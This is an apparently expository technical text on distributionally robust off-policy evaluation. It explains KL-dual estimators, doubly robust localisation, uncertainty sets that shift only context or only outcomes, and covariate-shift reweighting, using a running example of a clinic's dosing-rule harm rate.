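An earlier estimator by Louis Faury and colleagues looks almost the same but puts the weight inside the exponential. For costs it is

$$\inf_{a>0}\Big\{a\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{w_iC_i/a}+a\delta\Big\}.$$

Blanchet and colleagues show that if each cost is multiplied by its weight before entering the dual formula, the estimate does not converge to the worst-case cost, however large the log. To correct the average of $e^{C/a}$, the weight must multiply $e^{C/a}$ itself. Multiplying the cost instead changes the distribution whose worst case the dual computes. In the clinic's log, $w_iC_i$ is 5 in 1% of cases and 0 in the rest. Its mean is still 5%, but its values are much more spread out, so at $\delta=0.2$ the formula converges to 61% instead of 24%.

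Si and colleagues explain that this formula also lets the logging policy change. The worst case then includes environments in which the old rule picked different doses, even though those choices have already been made and the clinic knows their probabilities. For costs, the resulting limit is never below the true worst case, because it covers a larger set of environments. But it can be far too high, and the size of the excess depends on the old rule, which the clinic is about to stop using.

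The normalisation in step 2 keeps the estimate finite. The original version by Si and colleagues used the raw weights, which average 1 over many logs, but in any one log their average $S_n$ will be slightly above or below 1. As $a$ grows, the dual expression with raw weights behaves like $a(\log S_n+\delta)$ plus a constant. If $S_n<e^{-\delta}$, it falls without bound, and the estimated worst-case cost is minus infinity. Kallus and colleagues prove that the estimate diverges exactly when this condition holds, although in their version, which uses rewards, it goes to plus infinity.

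For the clinic, at $\delta=0.01$, the estimate fails if the log contains fewer than about 1,980 matching cases. The expected number in a log of 10,000 cases is 2,000, and about 31% of such logs contain too few. The same shortfall would lower the ordinary weighted estimate of the harm rate from 5% to 4.95%. Normalised weights prevent the failure because they form a probability distribution, so the estimate can never fall below the weighted average cost in the log.

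Si and colleagues report that the raw and normalised versions perform similarly for evaluating one fixed policy, and that normalisation helps much more when an algorithm searches for a good policy. This is consistent with the blow-up, which depends on the radius. At $\delta=0.2$, the blow-up requires the clinic's log to be 18% short of matching cases, which practically never happens for a single policy, but a search over many policies can find the ones whose weights happen to be too small. Blanchet and colleagues dropped the raw version.

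### Adding a model of the outcomes

If doctors chose the logged doses, the clinic has to estimate the logging probabilities, and errors in them carry over into a weighted estimate. Even with known probabilities, weighting is less precise than it could be because it doesn't use the cases with other doses to predict outcomes. Doubly robust estimators fix both problems in ordinary off-policy evaluation. They predict the cost of each case from its context and action, then use the weighted prediction errors to correct the average prediction.

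For an average cost, this takes one regression, $\mathbb E_0[C\mid X,A]$. The KL dual instead requires

$$f_0(X,A;a)=\mathbb E_0\big[e^{C/a}\mid X,A\big],$$

which is a different function for every $a$. Since the analyst does not know the best $a$ in advance, the obvious approach calls for infinitely many regressions. The clinic's harm indicator happens to be an exception. When $C$ is 0 or 1, $e^{C/a}=1+C(e^{1/a}-1)$, so one model of the harm probability gives $f_0$ for every $a$. Costs that vary in size have no such shortcut.

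Kallus and colleagues solve the problem by localisation, which means fitting the regressions only at a first guess of the best $a$. They begin with the condition that the derivative of the dual is zero. For costs it is

$$\log W_0(a)+\delta-\frac{W_1(a)}{a\,W_0(a)}=0,\qquad W_j(a)=\mathbb E_0\big[C^j e^{C/a}\big].$$

Only two averages appear in this equation, so two regressions are enough: $f_0$ and $f_1(X,A;a)=\mathbb E_0[C\,e^{C/a}\mid X,A]$. The method splits the log into several parts and holds out each in turn. From the remaining data it fits a model $\hat\pi_0$ of the logging probabilities. It also divides those data in half, computes a first guess $a_0$ from one half, usually with the self-normalised estimator, and fits the two regressions at $a_0$ on the other. The averages over the held-out cases are then

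$$\hat W_j(a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid X_i)\hat f_j(X_i,a')+\frac{\pi(A_i\mid X_i)}{\hat\pi_0(A_i\mid X_i)}\big(C_i^{\,j}e^{C_i/a}-\hat f_j(X_i,A_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $a'$ runs over the possible actions and each case uses the models fitted without it. Newton's method finds the $a$ that solves the equation with these estimates, and the worst-case cost is $a\log\hat W_0(a)+a\delta$. During the search the regressions stay fixed at $a_0$, while the term with the observed cost changes with $a$.

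Regressions fitted at the wrong $a$ are good enough because each regression appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the logging probabilities are right, the two terms cancel on average, whatever the regression predicts, so a bad first guess makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. If the probabilities are also estimated, the remaining bias is roughly the error in the probabilities multiplied by the combined error in the regressions and the first guess. The theory requires this product to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 cases, two errors of 0.1 each give a product of 0.01, which is the size of $1/\sqrt n$, so flexible machine-learning models can be accurate enough even though their errors shrink slowly as the number of cases grows.

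Kallus and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the estimate is asymptotically normal and semiparametrically efficient. Efficiency means that no other well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance in large samples without stronger assumptions about the environment. The result also holds when the logging probabilities are known, so fitting the outcome models can be worthwhile even when an automated policy produced the logs.

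Double robustness usually allows either model to be wrong, but the guarantee is weaker here. If the model of the logging probabilities is wrong, the first guess $a_0$ is usually wrong too, because it comes from the same probabilities. Even perfect regressions at the wrong $a_0$ do not fully correct the estimate. Kallus and colleagues suggest rerunning the method with its output as the new first guess, which reduces the error but requires more computation.

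### How the two estimators compare in simulation

Kallus and colleagues tested both estimators on artificial data with five actions and two recorded characteristics per case, each uniform between −1 and 1. Rewards were normally distributed, with a mean that depended on the characteristics and the action, and a standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5 that depended on the action. The target policy favored the same actions as the logging policy, but less strongly. The researchers estimated worst-case rewards at $\delta=0.1$, 0.2 and 0.3, both with known logging probabilities and with probabilities estimated by gradient-boosted trees, and repeated each experiment 30 times.

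With enough data, the localised estimator had a lower mean squared error in every setting. The slides for *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* report a reduction of up to a factor of ten. With about 10,000 cases or more, the localised estimator with estimated logging probabilities was competitive with methods that used the true ones. It could do worse than the self-normalised estimator when a small sample was combined with unknown logging probabilities and a large radius. Kallus and colleagues also normalised the weights inside their estimator, because this helped in small samples.

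The data came from one simple design with normally distributed rewards, which violate the theory's assumption that rewards are bounded. The results are decent evidence that the method works beyond its assumptions, but they do not show how many records a hospital would need. For a small log of doctors' decisions, the self-normalised estimator is probably the better starting point. It would be sensible to compute both estimators and distrust a certificate that depends on which one the analyst picks.

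### Continuous prices

Both methods assume a short list of actions. If a shop can charge any price, the chance that a logged price exactly equals the target policy's price is zero, and every case would get a weight of zero. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* adapts the localised estimator to this setting. A kernel function gives weight to logged prices near the target price, and its bandwidth $h$ determines how near they must be. The weight of a logged price $p$ is

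$$\frac{K\big((p-\pi(x))/h\big)}{h\,\pi_0(p\mid x)}.$$

A narrow bandwidth $h$ leaves few usable records, while a wide one counts sales at prices that the shop would not charge. With $T$ records, the statistical error is about $1/\sqrt{Th}$, and the error from using nearby prices is about $h^s$, where $s$ is 1 or 2 and measures the smoothness of the distribution of customers' valuations. The share of buyers can change smoothly with price even though each customer switches abruptly from buying to not buying at some price. Balancing the two errors gives $h\approx T^{-1/(2s+1)}$ and a total error of about $T^{-s/(2s+1)}$. With 10,000 records and $s=2$, the bandwidth is 0.16 on a price scale that ends at 1, and the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 1,600 records with exactly matching prices. A confidence bound on worst-case revenue must allow for both errors.

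The paper proves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for the regret of a policy learned from the log. Regret is the gap between the worst-case revenue of the learned policy and that of the best policy in the class. An earlier robust method for continuous actions, which used only weighting, had a rate of $T^{-1/4}$. At 10,000 records, ignoring constants, the rates are 0.1 for the earlier method and 0.046 or 0.025 for the new one, depending on $s$. This comparison slightly overstates the new method's advantage, because the earlier method covers outcomes other than sales.

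The pricing model also has more structure than the estimator uses. Revenue is either the price or zero, so one model of the purchase probability at each price would give the regressions for every $a$, as with the clinic's harm indicator, and localisation is not strictly necessary.

The theory also assumes that worst-case revenue is positive. This fails once the KL set includes a distribution under which no customer buys. If 40% of customers would refuse the policy's prices in the nominal environment, that happens at $\delta=-\log0.4\approx0.92$.

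### Choosing treatments from observational data

Mandal studies how to find a good policy from records whose treatment probabilities are unknown. Each person either receives a treatment or does not, and the uncertainty set covers only changes in who arrives. The method splits the data into three equal parts, using one to train a model of outcomes and another to train a model of treatment probabilities. Both models are trained to minimise worst-case squared error over the uncertainty set, because a model that is accurate on average in the old population could make large errors in the new one. For each person in the third part, the method uses both models to compute a doubly robust score, which estimates the effect of treating that person. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case average score over a KL, chi-square or CVaR set.

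Mandal proves that the regret shrinks at a rate of about $1/\sqrt n$, plus a term for the product of the two models' errors. A second algorithm's regret shrinks faster when few people have a treatment effect close to zero, because fewer decisions are then difficult. Its rate is $n^{-(1+m)/(2+m)}$, where a larger $m$ means fewer such people. For $m=1$ and 10,000 people, that is 0.002 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. In experiments modelled on California's GAIN welfare-to-work programme, with training and test data from different counties, the robust policies did better than the standard method under the shift and remained competitive without it.

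A policy with low regret can still exceed the cost limit, because even the best available policy may exceed it. Having few borderline cases makes it easier to choose between treatments, but not to estimate the chosen policy's worst-case cost. Mandal's objective also measures the benefit of each decision relative to the opposite decision, so certifying a limit would require replacing it with an absolute cost. The scores are noisy because each one includes a person's own luck as well as the average effect for similar people. The worst case can therefore put extra weight on people who were merely unlucky, much as the clinic's bounds did for its new branch.

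## Limiting which parts of the environment can change

The clinic's unrestricted KL bound of about 24% covers environments in which the patient mix and the effects of the drug both get worse. An organisation often has reason to expect only some parts of the environment to change. If the clinic opens a branch with the same drugs and protocols, it should expect a different mix of patients, but it has little reason to expect that a given dose will harm a given kind of patient more often. It can use this knowledge by building an uncertainty set in which only some parts of the environment can change.

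### Where the pessimism comes from

A case consists of a context $X$ and, under the target policy, a cost $C$. Its probability is the probability of the context times the probability of the cost in that context, and the KL divergence splits in the same way:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{X,C}\,\|\,P_{0;X,C})=\mathrm{KL}(P_X\,\|\,P_{0;X})+\mathbb E_{P_X}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{C\mid X}\,\|\,P_{0;C\mid X})\big].$$

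A joint set of radius $\delta$ limits only the sum of the shift in contexts and the shift in outcomes, so the worst environment can put the whole shift into either one, as Mu, Chandak and colleagues point out in *Factored DRO* (2022). The table shows the clinic's worst environments at a radius of 0.2. When only outcomes may change, the radius applies to each group of patients separately.

| What may change | Share of unusual cases | Harm in routine cases | Harm in unusual cases | Overall harm rate |
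|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 3% | 23% | 5% |
| Case mix only | 33% | 3% | 23% | 9.6% |
| Outcomes only | 10% | 19% | 52% | 22% |
| Anything | 17% | 15% | 64% | 24% |

When anything may change, about 88% of the divergence in the worst environment comes from the outcomes. The harm rate among routine patients rises fivefold, which is hard to imagine at a branch that uses the same drug. When only the case mix may change, the worst environment has the largest share $q$ of unusual cases that satisfies

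$$q\log\frac{q}{0.1}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.9}\le0.2 .$$

This gives $q\approx0.33$ and a harm rate of $0.67\times3\%+0.33\times23\%\approx9.6\%$, just inside the clinic's limit before any allowance for sampling error.

For more than two kinds of patient, let $m(X)=\mathbb E_0[C\mid X]$ be the policy's expected cost in each context. The worst case over contexts alone is the usual KL dual with $m(X)$ in place of $C$:

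$$\inf_{a>0}\Big\{a\log\mathbb E_0\big[e^{m(X)/a}\big]+a\delta\Big\}.$$

Averaging outcomes within each context removes the random variation between individual patients, so the worst case can no longer put extra weight on those who happened to be harmed. The clinic's harm indicator has a variance of 0.0475, of which differences between the two groups account for only 0.0036. Holding the outcomes fixed therefore lowers the bound by 14 points, while holding the case mix fixed lowers it by only two.

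*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) makes the same comparison for prediction models and shows that the worst case over joint distributions is an upper bound on the worst case over covariates. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) shows in an analytical example that a ball that ignores the structure of the shift has to be very large to contain the new environment, so the resulting solutions become more conservative as the shift grows.

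### Shifting only chosen variables

*Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts* (Singh, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) starts from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An extra node points to the variables $Z$ that the analyst expects to differ in the new environment, such as age. The uncertainty set contains every environment in which the distribution of $Z$ changes by a bounded amount while all the other mechanisms stay the same. The log alone is enough to compute the worst case if the graph leaves out no common causes and no other variable in it causes $Z$. Under these conditions, every environment in the set combines a new distribution of $Z$ with the old distribution of everything else given $Z$. For example, if the new patients are older, each age group still has the same distribution of illnesses as in the log.

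A cap of $1/\alpha$ on the density ratio of $Z$ determines the size of the set. Unlike the ratio bound $\Lambda$, this cap has no matching lower limit, so a group may vanish. Equivalently, the set contains all subpopulations that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the old population, and the worst case is $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ of the expected cost given $Z$. With $\alpha=1/4$, unusual cases at the clinic can rise from 10% to 40%, and the worst-case harm rate is 11%, which equals the rate at the new branch. If the same cap applied to individual cases, the worst case would be 20%, because the costliest quarter would contain all the harm.

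The algorithm multiplies each logged cost by its importance weight, averages the weighted costs of patients with the same $Z$, and takes the CVaR of those averages. Taking the CVaR of the individual weighted costs instead would bring back the joint set. When $Z$ is continuous, few patients share a value, so the method uses an upper bound from *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, which holds if the expected cost changes gradually with $Z$.

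A certificate also needs a confidence bound. Jeong and Namkoong (2020), in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, derive one for the average effect of a treatment over the same kind of set. If we replace the treatment effect with the cost of a policy that always takes the same action in a given context, their estimator becomes

$$\inf_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n(\hat m(X_i)-\eta)_+\Big\}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\hat h(X_i)\,w_i\,\big(C_i-\hat m(X_i)\big),$$

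where $w_i$ is the importance weight and $\hat h$ is $1/\alpha$ for patients in the costliest share $\alpha$ by predicted cost and 0 for everyone else. The first term is the worst case according to the outcome model $\hat m$, and the second corrects the model's errors among the patients who determine that worst case. With models fitted on separate parts of the data, no hidden confounding and adequate overlap, Jeong and Namkoong prove that their estimator is asymptotically normal, so an ordinary confidence interval applies. Smaller subpopulations need larger samples, because fewer records inform the correction.

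In a simulated bandit with two features and 2,000 logged cases, Singh and colleagues shifted one feature and measured each estimate's mean squared error against the policy's true value. The ordinary estimate was best for small shifts, their method for moderate shifts, and the joint set for the largest. They had set $\alpha=0.8$, which allows no group to become more than 25% more common, so a large shift falls outside such a set. Mean squared error penalises estimates that are too pessimistic as much as those that are too optimistic, but only the optimistic ones break a certificate's guarantee.

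### Asking people what may change

In their follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Off-Policy Evaluation via Human Inputs*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2022) ask domain experts to name the covariates that may shift. They argue that experts can usually say which covariates will change, but not by how much. To see whether real shifts affect only some covariates, they tested whether each feature's distribution, given all the other features, differed between ten US states in census data, between loans from before and after 2006, and between eleven hospitals in intensive-care data. Only 4 of the 28 loan features changed, and only a few pairs of states differed in every feature.

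They then evaluated a dosing policy for the blood thinner warfarin on records of 5,528 patients. The reward was 1 for a correct dose and 0 otherwise. The records include each patient's correct dose, so the policy's true value was known. The policy did worse for patients of unknown race, and the researchers increased their share by removing other patients. The set that let only race shift gave the most accurate estimates. The joint set had a mean squared error of about 0.7, so it was typically off by more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

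The method can also handle decisions made over many steps. The expert splits the state into a part $s^1$ whose transitions may change and a part $s^2$ whose transitions, given the new $s^1$, stay the same. In a sepsis simulator, for example, glucose levels might fluctuate differently while blood pressure, heart rate and oxygen respond as before. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Estimate both sets of transition probabilities by counting transitions in the log.
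2. For each state and action, average the value of the next state over $s^2$ for every possible new $s^1$.
3. Find the worst distribution of the new $s^1$ within the allowed bound.
4. Update the value of each state and repeat until the values settle.

The worst distribution in step 3 can be chosen separately for each state and action, so the set is rectangular.

Singh and colleagues prove that for KL sets, with $n$ logged transitions from every state-action pair, the estimation error is at most of order

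$$\frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}|\mathcal S|}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt n},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward. This shows that the method converges, but it is far too loose to use as a margin. The sepsis simulator has 1,440 states. With $\gamma=0.9$, the bound falls to $r_{\max}$ only after about 17 billion transitions from every pair, ignoring constants and logarithms.

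In that simulator, discharge earns a reward of 1 and death −1. Letting only the glucose dynamics shift lowered the estimated value of a learned policy from −0.037 to −0.662, while a joint set of the same nominal size lowered it to −0.939, close to the worst possible value. The restriction helped, but a certificate at −0.662 would still rule out very little. In a gridworld where an agent may slip towards a cliff, the joint set lowered the value by 27.4% and the restricted one by 24.6%. The difference was small because the restriction excluded only changes in a random noise feature.

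### Separate radii for contexts and outcomes

An analyst who expects both parts to move can give each its own limit. Mu and colleagues use a KL radius $\delta_c$ for the outcomes of each action in each context and another radius $\delta_x$ for the distribution of contexts. The worst case then takes two duals, one inside the other. For costs, the inner one gives the worst expected cost of action $a$ in context $x$,

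$$q(x,a)=\inf_{b>0}\Big\{b\log\mathbb E_0\big[e^{C/b}\mid x,a\big]+b\,\delta_c\Big\},$$

and the outer one finds the worst mix of contexts given those costs,

$$\inf_{b>0}\Big\{b\log\mathbb E_0\Big[\exp\Big(\tfrac1b\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\,q(X,a)\Big)\Big]+b\,\delta_x\Big\}.$$

The inner problems do not depend on the policy, so the analyst solves them once and can reuse the results for every candidate rule.

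Separate radii also fix a defect of the joint set, whose worst case depends only on the nominal harm rate when costs are 0 or 1. Suppose a second dosing rule harms 5% of routine patients and 5% of unusual ones. Its average harm rate equals that of the clinic's rule, so the joint KL bound is 24% for both. But a change in case mix alone can raise the harm rate of the clinic's rule to 9.6% and cannot change that of the second rule. Mu and colleagues found the corresponding problem in policy learning, where, with binary rewards, the joint method tended to learn the same policy as a method that ignores shifts.

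Their convergence theorem, with an error of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, covers a finite number of contexts whose nominal distribution is known. For continuous contexts, they predict the first few moments of the reward, usually five, and approximate the exponential with a Taylor series, but without a convergence guarantee. If an analyst applies this version to costs instead of rewards, every omitted term is positive, so truncating the series makes the bound too low. Harm indicators do not need the approximation.

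The experiments concern learned policies. In one, based on a trial of letters encouraging people to vote, the researchers trained a policy on one city and tested it in others chosen for their very different populations. With $\delta_c=0.001$, set low because they expected mostly context shift, their method beat the joint method and two other baselines in this experiment and in two further settings. In the simulated setting, where they varied the size of the shift, it did slightly worse than the non-robust method when the population hardly changed.

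Even a set restricted to the right mechanism can contain strange environments. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) studies a shift in how doctors order laboratory tests. In the worst case, sick patients become less likely to get a test and healthy patients become more likely to get one. Mu and colleagues suggest inspecting the worst distribution, which is easy to compute for KL sets, before choosing a radius.

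### Outcome shift alone

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, instead hold the distribution of contexts fixed. They argue that an analyst can often observe the new population and correct for it directly, as the next section describes. Nobody can observe the new outcomes before deployment, so the outcomes need a worst case. Their set allows the outcome distribution in each context to differ from the logged one by a KL divergence of up to $\delta$.

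Since each context has its own worst case, the dual variables become functions of $x$. For costs, the worst case is the minimum over functions $a(x)>0$ and $\eta(x)$ of

$$\mathbb E_0\Big[a(X)\,e^{(C-\eta(X))/a(X)-1}+\eta(X)+a(X)\,\delta\Big].$$

Like the localised estimator, the algorithm is doubly robust and fits its models on separate parts of the log. It uses one part to estimate the logging probabilities and the two functions, which the researchers model with splines. It uses another to fit a regression that predicts the expression in brackets from the context.

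Because the functions minimise the expression, small errors in them have only a second-order effect. Their estimates can therefore converge more slowly than the final estimate, as long as their error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. These errors also make the final estimate conservative in expectation, since any other choice of $a(x)$ and $\eta(x)$ gives a higher expected value. Wang and colleagues prove asymptotic normality under two further conditions. The product of the errors in the logging probabilities and the regression must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt n$, and the most costly outcome must have a probability below $e^{-\delta}$ in every context. For the clinic's unusual patients, the second condition holds up to $\delta\approx1.5$.

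In simulations with three actions and 19,500 records, policies learned with this method had a worst-case reward of 0.168 at $\delta=0.1$, against 0.062 for the joint method of Si and colleagues. This comparison favours the new method because it maximises that same worst-case reward. When the researchers instead perturbed the rewards at random in 100 test sets and recorded the lowest average, the results were closer, at 0.217 against 0.202. The new method also did better on data from a trial of counselling for French job seekers. For evaluating a fixed policy, the gain depends on how much of the joint bound came from possible changes in the population. For the clinic, the bound falls only from 24% to 22%.

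### Guarding against a wrong outcome model

Some robust methods keep the context distribution fixed and guard against errors in the outcome model instead. *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem that a model trained on the old rule's actions may predict badly for the new rule's actions. Its method considers all outcome models that agree with the log on certain averages, and chooses the prediction that does best against the worst of them on the cases the new rule would create. The method is called "triply robust" because it uses this prediction inside a doubly robust estimator.

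Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, extend the method to a new population. Let $W(x,a)$ be the probability of a context and action in the log divided by their probability in deployment. The predicted outcome is a weighted average of a fitted value $f(x,a)$ and a default value $\mu_0$:

$$\mu(x,a)=\frac{k\,W(x,a)\,f(x,a)+\mu_0/\sigma_0^2}{k\,W(x,a)+1/\sigma_0^2},$$

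where $k$ comes from the training data and $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the default. If the two values get equal weight at $W=1$, the fitted value gets only 9% at $W=0.1$. For a dose that the log barely covers, the prediction is therefore close to the default. Liu and colleagues suggest the midpoint of the possible range, which would be a 50% chance of harm.

To compute $W$, the analyst needs contexts from the new population, for example to train a classifier that separates them from the logged ones. The method evaluates the policy only in that population. Guo and colleagues bound the method's bias, but the bound is too loose for the clinic. If the log covers 80% of the new cases and the default is 50%, the uncovered cases alone contribute $\sqrt{0.2\times0.25}$, or 22 percentage points, to the bound.

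It performs well as a point estimate. On nine classification datasets converted to bandit problems, the new methods were the most accurate in over 90% of 360 conditions where only the policy changed. Where the contexts changed too, they were the most accurate in 78% of 1,260 conditions with known density ratios and 68% with estimated ones. With estimated ratios, the version that ignored the change in contexts was the most accurate 690 times and the version that corrected for it only 161 times, which suggests that correcting with an estimated ratio can be less accurate than not correcting at all.

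### When the fixed parts move

A narrow set gives a smaller upper bound on harm only because it excludes environments, and the clinic's case-mix bound of 9.6% is so close to the limit that even a small mistake about which ones to exclude could matter. If unusual cases rise to 33% and the harm rate among routine patients rises from 3% to slightly above 3.5%, overall harm exceeds the limit.

Such a change can happen even if the drug affects every individual exactly as before. Suppose half the unusual patients have kidney disease and a harm rate of 40%, while the other half have a rate of 6%. If the share with kidney disease rises to three quarters, the harm rate among unusual patients rises from 23% to 31.5%. If the clinic does not record kidney disease, this covariate shift looks like an outcome shift in its data. If the clinic does record the disease and includes it in the context, the case-mix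 bound at the same radius rises from 9.6% to about 12%, and the rule fails. A covariate-only bound can therefore be lower just because the clinic records less about its patients.

The warfarin test has a similar weakness. The researchers removed patients from the existing records, so those left in the unknown-race category were still the same kind of people. A hospital that records race less often would put different patients in that category, and the policy's accuracy for them could change. Assuming that only age shifts carries the same risk if a hospital's patients are older because it opened a ward for the frail. Singh and colleagues warn against relying on robust estimates without scrutinizing the causal assumptions enough.

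One source of support is knowledge of the mechanism, such as knowing that the drug formulation and monitoring protocol are unchanged. The clinic can also compare harm rates for the same dose and kind of patient across earlier years or existing branches, especially where the case mix has already changed. Outcomes from the new branch under the old rule would be more direct evidence, but precise checks need many patients. To rule out a rise in routine harm from 3% to 3.5% with a one-sided 95% bound, the clinic needs about 3,150 routine cases with the new rule's dose, under the usual normal approximation and even if the observed rate is exactly 3%. If the old rule chooses that dose 20% of the time, the clinic needs about 15,750 routine patients in total. Failing to find a difference in a small sample is much weaker evidence.

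When the evidence leaves some doubt, the clinic can give the outcomes a small radius instead of fixing them. With a radius of 0.2 for the case mix and 0.001 for the outcomes, the worst-case harm rates are 3.8% for routine patients and 24.9% for unusual ones. The overall worst case is 10.8%, so the rule no longer passes.

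## Moving an estimate to a population whose covariates are known

A clinic often has the ages, diagnoses and histories of the patients registered at a new branch before any of them has received a dose under the new rule. It can use these records to estimate the harm rate for the branch's actual case mix, instead of the worst harm rate over a set of possible mixes. For the branch with 40% unusual cases, the estimate is 11%, which is over the 10% limit. The case-mix bound of 9.6% was below this rate because its radius of 0.2 was too small to include the branch.

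### Weighting each logged case twice

Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, study the case where the analyst has contexts, actions and outcomes from the old population but only contexts from the new one. Their example is an advertiser who tests a campaign in one region and then expands to others.

Let $P_1$ be the branch's environment. The usual conditions on the logging policy still apply, and the new population adds two more. The outcome of an action in a given context must have the same distribution in both populations, and every context that occurs at the branch must have some chance of appearing in the log. The policy's cost at the branch is then

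$$J(\pi,P_1)=\sum_x P_1(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mathbb E_0[C\mid x,a].$$

Multiplying and dividing by $P_0(x)\,\pi_0(a\mid x)$ turns this into an average over the log:

$$J(\pi,P_1)=\mathbb E_0\big[\omega(X)\,w\,C\big],\qquad \omega(x)=\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)}.$$

Here $w$ is the usual importance weight, and the density ratio $\omega$ corrects for the old clinic's mix of patients. The branch's density ratios are 2/3 for routine cases and 4 for unusual ones, so the harm rate is $0.9\times\frac23\times3\%+0.1\times4\times23\%=11\%$.

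With two kinds of patient, the clinic can find $\omega$ by counting. With many covariates it has to fit a function $g(x)$ to a ratio that it never observes. Kato and colleagues use a least-squares method, which works because $\mathbb E_0[g\,\omega]=\mathbb E_1[g]$. The squared error of the fit is then

$$\mathbb E_0\big[(g-\omega)^2\big]=\mathbb E_0[g^2]-2\,\mathbb E_1[g]+\text{constant}.$$

The first average comes from the log and the second from the branch's files, so the analyst can minimise the error without knowing $\omega$. The analyst can also pool the two sets of files and train a classifier to predict which population each patient comes from. To estimate $\omega$, the analyst then multiplies the predicted odds that a patient belongs to the branch by the ratio of the log's size to the branch's.

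### The doubly robust estimator and its precision

Kato and colleagues add an outcome model $\hat f(x,a)$. With $n$ logged cases and $n_1$ branch patients with contexts $Z_j$, their estimator for costs is

$$\hat J_1=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\omega(X_i)\,\hat w_i\,\big(C_i-\hat f(X_i,A_i)\big)+\frac1{n_1}\sum_{j=1}^{n_1}\sum_a\pi(a\mid Z_j)\,\hat f(Z_j,a).$$

The second sum predicts the cost for the branch's own patients, and the first uses the log to correct the predictions. The estimate converges to the true cost if either the outcome model or the product of the two weights is correct. Known logging probabilities are enough to guarantee this in ordinary off-policy evaluation, but not here, because $\omega$ may still be wrong. A standard doubly robust estimator without $\omega$ is reliable in the new population only if the outcome model is correct.

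Under the same kind of conditions as for the localised estimator, it is asymptotically normal with variance

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E_0\big[\omega^2w^2\,\mathrm{Var}(C\mid X,A)\big]+\frac1{n_1}\,\mathrm{Var}_1\big(m(Z)\big),$$

where $m(x)$ is again the policy's expected cost in context $x$. Kato and colleagues prove that this variance is the efficiency bound, and that knowing the logging probabilities does not lower it.

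If the clinic has 10,000 logged cases and 1,000 registered branch patients, and the old rule chose the new rule's dose 20% of the time, the standard error is 1.25 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 for the old population. Nearly all of it comes from the unusual cases, because only about 200 of them in the log received the new rule's dose, and these determine the estimated harm rate for 40% of the branch. The approximate 95% upper bound is 13.1%. At a second branch, where 20% of cases are unusual, the estimate is 7% and the bound is 8.2%, so the rule passes there. It would still pass with up to about 27% unusual cases.

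Kato and colleagues tested the doubly robust estimator on classification datasets converted to bandit problems. They drew 800 records, used the features to assign 70% to the log and the rest to the new population, and repeated this 20 times. On a dataset of vehicle silhouettes, the estimator's mean squared error was between 0.019 and 0.037 across three logging policies. The error was 0.038 to 0.213 for an outcome model alone, and 0.233 to 0.576 for weighting alone with the same density-ratio method. The ranking was less stable on satellite images. When the logging policy chose at random, weighting alone had an error of 0.022 and the doubly robust estimator 0.154. Even on the vehicle data, the doubly robust estimator's typical error was 14 to 19 percentage points in a success rate, which would be too large for checking a 10% limit. The clinic would need far more data or far fewer covariates.

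### When the same context means the same thing

Whether outcomes stay the same in a given context depends on what the context records. Causal inference researchers have worked on this problem for clinical trials, whose participants often differ from the patients whom doctors later treat. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, consider a trial in Los Angeles and ask what it implies for New York, where people are older. If the cities differ only in the factors that determine age, then

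$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z),$$

where $do(x)$ means that everyone receives treatment $x$, $z$ is an age group, and the star marks New York. This is the clinic's calculation with age groups in place of routine and unusual cases.

The formula fails if $z$ is language skill, which has no effect on the outcome but correlates with age, and the cities differ only in how people acquire the skill. A New Yorker with a given skill level is then likely to differ in age from someone in Los Angeles with the same level, so the skill-specific results from Los Angeles don't apply to New York. The correct estimate for New York is the unadjusted Los Angeles result.

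A clinic can make this mistake with its own labels. Suppose doctors judge which patients are "unusual", and those at a new branch give that label to 10% of patients when the old clinic would have given it to 40%. Reweighting by the label predicts a 5% harm rate, but the true rate is 11%. Comparing the covariates would not reveal the error, because after reweighting, the recorded mix matches the log perfectly.

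To check whether reweighting by $z$ is valid, Bareinboim and Pearl draw a causal graph and add an extra node pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. Reweighting is valid if, after deleting all arrows into the treatment, the treatment and $z$ together block every path from the extra nodes to the outcome. The treatment must also not change $z$. If $z$ is a biomarker on the path from treatment to disease, the formula needs $P^*(z\mid x)$, the biomarker's distribution among New Yorkers who received treatment $x$, in place of $P^*(z)$. The clinic therefore cannot include blood pressure measured after the dose in a patient's context.

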